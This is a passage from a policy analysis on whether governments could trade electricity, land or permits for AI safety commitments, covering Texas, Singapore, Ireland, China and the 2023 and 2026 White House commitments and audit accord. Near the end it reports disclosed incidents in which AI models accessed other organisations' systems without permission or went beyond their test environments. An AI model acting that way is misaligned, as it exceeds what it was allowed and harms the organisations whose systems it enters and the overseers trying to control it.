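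Local governments add their own concessions. Abilene granted a tax abatement for the OpenAI campus, where Oracle had taken delivery of 618 MW by September 2026. Oracle's representatives say that the city will still collect about $30 million a year and that the site will provide 1,000 long-term jobs. According to Kern, the Texas Tribune reported that running the site would take about 100 people. If each gigawatt brings in $10 billion a year, 618 MW would bring in about $6 billion, and the city would collect about 0.5% of that. Abilene's sales tax revenue has also risen, but rents have gone up by nearly 50%.

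Officials sometimes negotiate without knowing which company is behind a project. In Hood County, Texas, developers asked commissioners to support a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without naming the company. McEntush explains that companies use code names while they look for sites because a famous buyer drives up prices. A county that cannot identify the company cannot judge how much the site is worth to that company or ask what it intends to train there.

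Tax relief made more sense when developers could build almost anywhere. When grid connections are scarce, a month's head start is worth $1 billion per gigawatt to a developer, far more than a county could usually offer in property tax. A place that can supply power quickly probably gives tax relief unnecessarily, partly because the officials who grant it don't control the connection and partly because they can't be sure that the next county won't offer the same. The chairman of the Texas Senate's finance committee has called the state's incentives unsustainable, and other legislators have proposed ending them.

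### Would a safety term send developers next door?

Suppose a neighbouring state would take three months longer than Texas to connect a planned 1 GW site, and both offer the same tax relief. Texas's head start is then worth $3 billion to the developer, which would accept conditions costing up to that much. If Texas ends its sales tax exemption while the neighbour keeps one worth $2.2 billion, only $0.8 billion is left to cover Texas's other conditions, such as grid upgrades and water recycling. Outside audits might still be affordable within that amount, but a rule that held back a major model for several months would cost more, and the developer would build across the border.

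A developer cannot move a finished building, so it would accept almost any safety term that cost less than waiting. Texas could have imposed such terms on the 17 projects that were waiting only for permission. But imposing new terms after a company has spent billions would give every later developer a reason to build elsewhere.

The commission could not add a testing requirement on its own authority. According to White & Case, the conditions it sets for data centres beside existing power plants must be reasonable and necessary for grid reliability. Like FERC, it would struggle to show that testing a model meets that standard. The legislature could change the law, and had received several data centre bills by early December 2026.

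A duty to disclose is the safety term Texas could most easily add. Batch Zero already requires many applicants to declare that they have a customer for the site, and ERCOT can ask for the contract as evidence, which would help the state identify the AI developer when the applicant is a landlord. Texas could also ask whether that developer will train frontier models there, how it will protect the weights, and which outside body has tested its models. Adding three questions to a list of 250 would be almost no burden, so few developers would leave over them. Judging by the audit, nearly all would answer if their connection depended on it, though the state would still need someone able to judge the answers.

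If Texas wants to impose more expensive requirements, it would do better to regulate the sale of models to Texans than the sites where developers train them. A developer can avoid a condition on a Texas grid connection by building in New Mexico, but it would have to give up its Texas customers to avoid a sales rule.

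## Singapore, Ireland and China: electricity granted on conditions

Even Texas, which controls its own grid, has to worry that developers will build in a neighbouring state. Singapore's national government owns industrial land, plans the electricity supply and chooses which data centres go ahead. Since 2022 it has granted new capacity in return for commitments from developers. Ireland has also attached conditions to electricity because it had too little, while several Chinese provinces have done so because they had plenty.

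### Singapore's pause and its two rounds

Singapore stopped new data centres after a building boom. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's parliamentary answer, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the government approved 14 data centres with 768 MW of computing capacity on state industrial land in five years, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five. In 2019 it told the industry that it would release no more state land for data centres and allow no new ones on state land already in use. Because the government was the landlord, it could do this without a moratorium law like New York's.

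The shortage that followed was partly the government's choice. Singapore is short of land and water and has climate commitments to meet, but the Ministry of Digital Development and Information confirmed in an answer that there is no fixed ceiling on data centre capacity (MDDI, 2026). The government decides how much to release and when. It lifted the pause in 2022 and has since run two competitive rounds, which together released about 280 MW.

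| | Pilot round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Winners announced | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity | about 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Proposals | more than 20 | more than 20 |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |
| Energy efficiency (PUE) | 1.3 | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | One of the aims | At least half of the supply |

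The Economic Development Board (EDB), which seeks investors, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates digital services, ran both rounds. For the pilot, EDB set broad aims (efficiency, international connections and a contribution to the economy) and let companies propose how to meet them. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023) credits the winners with liquid cooling, more submarine cable capacity and spending in Singapore beyond the data centres.

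The second round had firmer terms, set out in EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). New sites needed a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or lower. PUE is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so a site with 50 MW of computers could draw at most 62.5 MW. At least half of a new site's power had to come from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia, or solar panels on the building. Applicants also had to state how much they would invest and propose research, training or partnerships with local companies. The four winners got 50 MW each and must build on Jurong Island, where a state agency is preparing a low-carbon data centre park, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The park could eventually reach 700 MW, according to Caillavet's *Singapore Launches Application Process for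 200MW of New Data Centres* (2025).

The green energy condition is probably the most expensive. Half of 62.5 MW, running all year, is about 274 gigawatt-hours. If green fuel adds 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the winner pays an extra $27 million a year. A cloud company that fills the site with AI chips might earn $500 million a year, assuming the $10 billion per gigawatt used earlier, and could easily afford this. A landlord that only rents out the building earns far less and would have to pass the cost on.

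A contest also spares officials from guessing what access is worth. The officials in Hood County, Texas, who negotiated over a project without knowing whose it was, had no such help. Suppose five companies want four slots, and a slot is worth $100 million, $90 million, $80 million, $70 million and $60 million more to them than their best alternatives. To be sure of a slot, each of the top four has to offer promises that cost it a little over $60 million, because the fifth company would offer up to $60 million. Singapore judges proposals as a whole, so the result is less exact than in an auction. But with more than 20 proposals for four places, it can turn down any one company and lose almost nothing.

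Most of the winners, including Equinix, Digital Realty, Keppel, ST Telemedia and GDS, rent data center space to cloud companies and other businesses. Microsoft runs its own cloud. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trains large models and is the closest to a frontier developer, but its award was a shared part of an 80 MW round. An award of 50 MW can serve many users, but it is a small fraction of the capacity of the gigawatt campuses that frontier developers now build.

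The promises tend to be local. DayOne, the former international arm of GDS, is building a 20 MW site on capacity from the pilot round. News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* reports that the project came with a research partnership with the National University of Singapore on data centres in tropical climates. The first phase was due in 2026, three years after the award.

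A frontier developer would more likely use the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme, through which the government negotiates separately with companies that offer something unusual. The government could ask for outside testing in those negotiations.

### From promises to licence conditions

Singapore made its first capacity awards before it had a licensing system for data centres. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 with support from all members, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from the ministry MDDI, refers to commitments that companies made "in exchange for being awarded new DC capacity". The government can now enforce those commitments as licence conditions.

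Anyone operating a data centre with at least 3 MW of computing equipment will need a licence that states how much capacity it may run. Clause 27 of the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) lets IMDA attach any conditions it chooses, including conditions for a single company. The clause lists examples, such as opening by a certain date, carrying out the business activities promised in the application, and funding a low-carbon energy project. The list doesn't include model testing, but it does not limit the general power. A company could perhaps argue in court that testing AI models has nothing to do with a law about data centres, though the bill also lets IMDA weigh the public interest and "any other matters" that may be relevant.

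This is much more freedom than FERC has. Singapore already makes research partnerships and job creation conditions of access to power, though these are no more related to electricity than model testing is.

IMDA can also change a licence condition later, normally after giving the company at least 28 days to respond. The fine for operating without a licence is small (up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction), so the power to suspend or revoke licences matters more. A company with a finished building could do little but comply with a new condition. The government has reason to use these powers sparingly, because it promotes Singapore to investors partly on its predictable rules.

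### How much moved to Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, is the obvious alternative to Singapore, but nobody has a good measure of how much building the pause sent there. If Singapore had kept approving about 150 MW a year, it would have approved some 600 MW between the pause in 2019 and the first awards in July 2023. Roughly that much capacity had to go elsewhere, and only part of it will have gone to Johor.

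EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity* reports that Malaysia approved 143 data centre projects nationwide, worth RM144.4 billion (roughly $35 billion), between 2021 and June 2025. Johor appears to have a large share, since its data centres use 9.07 million litres of water a day, according to government figures, against 0.47 million in Selangor, Kuala Lumpur and Putrajaya together. This 19-to-1 ratio surely overstates the difference in capacity, because some cooling systems use far more water than others. Some of the demand also had little to do with Singapore, because Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia that US export rules kept them from buying.

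Singapore's agencies seem to have accepted that some demand for data centres would go abroad. When they chose the pilot winners, they gave credit for links to foreign data centres that would complement Singapore's capacity. Singapore kept the customers who valued advantages such as its banks, submarine cables and stable government, and could demand a good deal of them.

The alternatives to Singapore have since narrowed a little. Malaysia began restricting new data centres in early 2026, but only those not meant for AI, according to Tech Stories' *S'pore, M'sia just changed the data centre game* (2026). Thailand froze new approvals the same year. Singapore's own power shortage may also ease. Reed Smith notes that its energy regulator aims to import about 6 GW of low-carbon electricity by 2035, nearly four times the country's current data centre capacity of 1.6 GW. If those imports arrive,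 land and carbon targets will still limit building, but the government will find it harder to claim that it has no electricity to spare.

### Ireland: bring a power station

Ireland's limits also followed rapid growth. The country's electricity demand rose 30% in ten years, and data centres account for much of the increase, according to the regulator's figures in GridBeyond's *CRU firms up new data centre requirements*. In November 2021 the regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the network companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this suited the needs of the electricity system. The companies had to consider the data centre's location, its own generation and its readiness to cut demand. Around Dublin, where most of the data centres are, the grid operator EirGrid expected to accept hardly any new ones before 2028. The CRU said that a moratorium would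 be inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the Dublin law firm William Fry, describes the effect as a de facto moratorium.

The CRU replaced this on 12 December 2025. For data centres above 10 MVA (about 10 MW), DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists three criteria:

- new generation on site or close by that can run on demand;
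- new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the site's annual consumption;
- a location where the network can take the load.

The generators must supply the wider market as well as the data centre. The renewable duty takes effect "eventually", according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025), and the new wind or solar farms must be in the Republic. Although the policy's title refers to large energy users, it applies only to new data centre applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

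A data centre that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. Supplying 80% of that, about 700 gigawatt-hours, would take around 270 MW of Irish wind capacity, assuming the wind farm produces 30% of its rated output on average. If the company also built enough gas generation to cover its own demand, the gas plant would cost about $500 million at the price Holbrook and colleagues give for off-grid plants.

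In Ireland, the CRU requires developers to provide the kind of power plant they would otherwise buy to do without the grid, and renewables as well. In the earlier American example, the cost of such a plant capped what a government could ask for. Since the company must provide the plant anyway, its connection gives it backup, a market for its spare output and a location in Ireland, which leaves the government little to bargain with. O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, welcome the policy as a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system that replaces a near-freeze with clear rules.

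It is unclear whether many companies will accept those conditions. The 2021 direction held back new connections, but there is no reliable public count of applications under the policy that replaced it. The most likely applicants are the American cloud and internet companies that already serve Europe from Ireland, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Those with large Irish campuses have more reason to expand there than a developer looking for somewhere to train a model.

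All the Irish conditions concern electricity or carbon. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) describes the CRU, Ireland's energy regulator, as balancing security of supply, grid constraints and national emissions targets. Requiring model testing would fall well outside that role. The regulator would also gain little from it, because the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them.

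### China: cheap power for domestic chips

The Chinese case is less well documented. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that local governments were cutting the electricity bills of large data centres by up to half if they ran on Chinese chips. According to Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity to cover up the power efficiency*, the report named the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia and said that data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Reuters repeated the story but could not immediately confirm it, according to LexisNexis' *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips*.

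In September 2025 Beijing banned companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Several technology groups then complained to regulators that chips from Huawei and Cambricon were expensive to run, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent benefited from the electricity discounts, according to The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development*. These companies run large clouds and also train large models, so they were closer to frontier developers than most of the customers in Singapore or Ireland.

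Tech Channel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption* cites industry experts who say the Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20. If that comparison is for the same work, a job that costs 100 yuan in electricity on H20s would cost 130 to 150 yuan on domestic chips, and 65 to 75 yuan after the full discount. A discount of 23% to 33% would have offset the difference.

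Electricity is a small part of the total cost, though. At 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, power for a 1 GW site costs about $525 million a year, so a half-price tariff saves about $260 million. The chips for an American site of that size cost about $7 billion a year over five years. No company would give up a clearly better chip to save less than 4% of the chip cost. The ban determined what companies bought, and the discount reduced the cost for those that had already lost the choice. This may be why there is no good evidence that the discounts changed what anyone bought.

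Unlike Singapore, China's western provinces, such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, have electricity to spare, though the country is short of advanced chips. National policy steers data centres towards the big solar and wind farms there, as Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes. A province with spare power has no reason to refuse a data centre, and a company it refused could go to the next province. So it cannot use access as a threat, but it can offer cheaper electricity to companies that accept its conditions. Companies that decline still get electricity at the normal rate.

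Singapore and Ireland set conditions that would stretch their scarce electricity further or add to it. The Chinese provinces instead used plentiful electricity to build up the scarce supply of chips, by giving domestic chip makers customers who would help pay for better chips.

### If the condition were model testing

Governments can check most of these terms without expert knowledge of AI. A meter shows a site's efficiency, an inspector can see whether it has a gas turbine, and anyone who opens a server can tell a Huawei chip from an Nvidia one. But to check that a developer has properly tested a model, a government needs access to the model and people who understand the results. Singapore is better placed than most to do this, since IMDA also developed AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. A provincial energy office in Gansu would have to bring in outside experts.

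Singapore's law treats whoever has the greatest authority over a data centre's operating policies as its operator, so the condition would often fall on a landlord, as at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site. The law also licenses large cloud providers, but those licences are meant to prevent outages and security failures.

A developer could also move its training to Johor, much as it could leave Texas for New Mexico. Even if a rule covered every large model served from Singaporean data centres, the developer could avoid it by serving users from Johor, with a delay that few would notice.

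Singapore also has little more reason than a Texas county to ask for testing, since nearly all the benefit would go to people elsewhere. China has a simpler route for its own developers because its law already requires providers of public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment. A province could still require more in exchange for discounted electricity. An outside audit would probably cost a developer less than the $260 million a year that the discount is worth on a 1 GW site, so the developer would have good reason to agree.

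Singapore could try the idea inexpensively in its next round of applications, if it holds one. EDB and IMDA plan to review the need for another round between February and August 2028. They could give credit to applicants whose tenants agree to outside testing of any frontier model they train or serve at the site. Landlords with tenants such as Google or Meta, which accepted outside audits in the September 2026 accord, could offer this at little extra cost. The government could then enforce the promise through the landlord's licence, which it cannot do under the accord.

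## Safety commitments made without a trade, 2023 and 2026

Google and Meta agreed to outside audits in September 2026, although nobody had offered them land or electricity in return. Developers had also made safety promises to the White House in 2023, when chips were short. By contrast, Biden's order of January 2025 tied model testing to leases of scarce land, but no developer signed a lease on its terms.

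### The 2023 commitments and the reporting order

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff, and to publish what their models could and could not do. They also committed to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated content, research social harms, and use AI on problems such as cancer. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4.

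Eight more companies joined in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. A company that broke its commitments would face no punishment. The White House (2024) announced in July 2024 that Apple had also joined.

The pressure on the companies was political. In July, eight months after ChatGPT's release, the White House announced that it was drafting an executive order and would seek legislation. The companies wrote that their promises would last until regulations covering much the same issues took effect, so they evidently expected regulation.

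The 2023 signatories included most of the companies that decided who got H100s. Nvidia allocated the chips among buyers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rented them out. The administration obtained the same kind of promises from Nvidia as from Adobe, a software company. The published commitments did not require Nvidia or the cloud companies to favour developers that tested their models.

The executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by requiring reports on training, security and safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text, titled *Executive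 Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Computing power therefore determined who had to report, but the order offered computing power only to researchers, through a pilot programme. The reporting duty, which rested on the Defense Production Act, ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The June 2026 order

Seventeen months later, Trump signed his own order on testing frontier models. Mondaq attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

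Trump had planned to sign a stronger version of the executive order on 21 May, which would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he rejected it a few hours before the ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* identifies the concern as American competitiveness. The version he signed privately on 2 June cut the review to 30 days.

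Developers choose whether to submit a model. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. PPC Land (2026) lists the order's other main parts as a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information, stronger defences for federal agencies and more hiring with the help of AI. None of these gives a developer electricity, land or chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune.

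Developers might have been able to afford the 90-day version of the review as part of a trade. Anthropic was earning about $3.9 billion a month at its May 2026 rate. If a new model adds 10% to that, a delay costs about $390 million a month, or $1.2 billion over 90 days. That is well below the $4 billion that a developer might give for a 1 GW grid connection ready on time. The federal government does not control grid connections, but instead of shortening the review, it could have offered land or faster permits to developers that accepted 90 days.

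### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The accord's single page of text sets out four layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported that administration officials met the six companies again on 3 December and set dates for each layer (CNA, 2026).

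| Layer | What the companies promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work, and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
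| Board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditors, and see that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor will check. The board committee may meet on the day those standards are due, when the auditor is very unlikely to have finished a serious assessment. At that first meeting, the committee will probably confirm that the company has appointed people but learn little about whether its controls work.

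Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no testing method. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and that the text mentions no consequence for breaking a promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

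The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company is responsible for safety. It is weaker on transparency and security. The July 2023 signatories promised to publish their models' capabilities and to protect unreleased weights, and the accord's four layers include neither promise.

The accord's wording also shows no sign of a trade. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, and nothing it quotes mentions electricity, permits, land or chips. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), includes no terms on these either.

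The government might instead have offered legal protection for the regular meetings the companies agreed to hold to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Protection would have been valuable to the companies and would have required no electricity from the government, but the published terms don't include it.

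### Data centres on the same afternoon

Trump talked to reporters about safety and data centres in the same conversation. With the executives standing behind him, he repeated his support for building data centres quickly and promised that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story. He also said the executives had agreed to spend more on local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

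The closest thing to a bargain that day was therefore between the companies and people living near their data centres, with money for schools in return for less opposition. Neither Reuters nor Associated Press reported that federal help with data centres depended on the safety promises, or that any executive had asked for such help in return. The lunch was private, so an unreported understanding is possible.

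Trump's remarks make a trade less likely. He said that if local opposition continued, the data centres would "be forced to go overseas or other locations". By saying this publicly, he signalled to developers that they had good alternatives and that he feared losing them. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology. Developers had little reason to believe that he would withhold permits over an audit.

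The companies also already had much of what they wanted. Trump signed an order speeding up data centre permits in July 2025, 14 months before the accord. At a White House dinner in September 2025, he told technology executives, "We're making it very easy for you in terms of electric capacity", and also mentioned permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Basks in Tech Leaders’ Spending Vows at White House Dinner* (2025). He could have asked for safety commitments then, before the help arrived.

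### Two lists of signatories

Four companies (Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed both the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on electricity costs, in March 2026, and the safety accord, in September. The table also includes the 2023 commitments.

| Company | 2023 safety commitments | March 2026 energy pledge | September 2026 safety accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | July | Yes | Yes |
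| OpenAI | July | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | July | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | July | Yes | No |
| Oracle | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | July | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | September | No | Yes |

The White House dealt with the same four companies on two subjects in seven months, using a separate document for each. Putting both sets of promises in one document would not have created a trade, because the pledge offered no access to electricity.

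Microsoft and Amazon are the most informative cases. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the September lunch without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments. Both also build data centres on a vast scale, so they need federal goodwill at least as much as OpenAI does. If help with infrastructure had depended on signing the accord, they should have been among the first to sign.

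A simpler explanation for the absence of Amazon and Microsoft is that the White House may have wanted signatures mainly from companies known for their frontier models, and these two are better known for selling computing power. This doesn't explain why Nvidia signed, since developers know it mostly as a supplier. But Nvidia depends on Washington for export licences, which gives it the clearest reason of any signatory to please the president.

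### Why the companies signed

The inequality in the first section implies that a developer that gets no access in return should accept only terms that place no burden on it or benefit it in some other way. The accord seems to have placed little burden on the companies. The Associated Press notes that they were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, and many AI developers already had internal safety teams. This does not explain what the companies gained.

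Recent incidents explain the accord's timing and much of its wording. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. As Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" follows directly from these disclosures. The June order also followed a jump in what models could do to software. Companies that had disclosed incidents had an obvious reason to accept an auditor, particularly as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

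Public opinion mattered more to Trump. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and data centres were unpopular in many districts. But the administration held its follow-up meeting and set the deadlines a month after the vote, so the accord was probably more than a campaign gesture.

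Fear of regulation is harder to judge. Trump was not threatening any and had ruled out "guardrails" that morning. But several states had passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, Illinois required safety audits, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the accord's principles, including outside evaluation. A voluntary audit gives a company something to point to when legislators propose a compulsory one. In the accord, the signatories agreed only that "over time" it may make sense to turn the four layers into law.

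Sacks made a similar argument for the energy pledge in March, calling it a much better approach than Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on new data centres (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). In both cases companies made voluntary promises while politicians were proposing stricter measures. This explanation fits Anthropic badly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down and told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Anthropic probably signed because it wanted more oversight.

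Dependence on federal help may still have played a part. Companies that want permits and export licences have reason to stay on good terms with a president who likes signing ceremonies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. But this dependence gives companies only a general reason to please him. It did not lead Microsoft or Amazon to join, and it cannot explain why Trump asked for so little if he had strong leverage.

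Most of the companies' promises therefore came from incidents and the prospect of stricter laws, not from scarcity. These pressures fade. The 2023 reporting duty ended with a change of president, and the companies' 2026 promises could weaken if a year passes without another break-in. A developer that had promised audits in a site lease or a chip licence would still have to allow them after the pressure faded.
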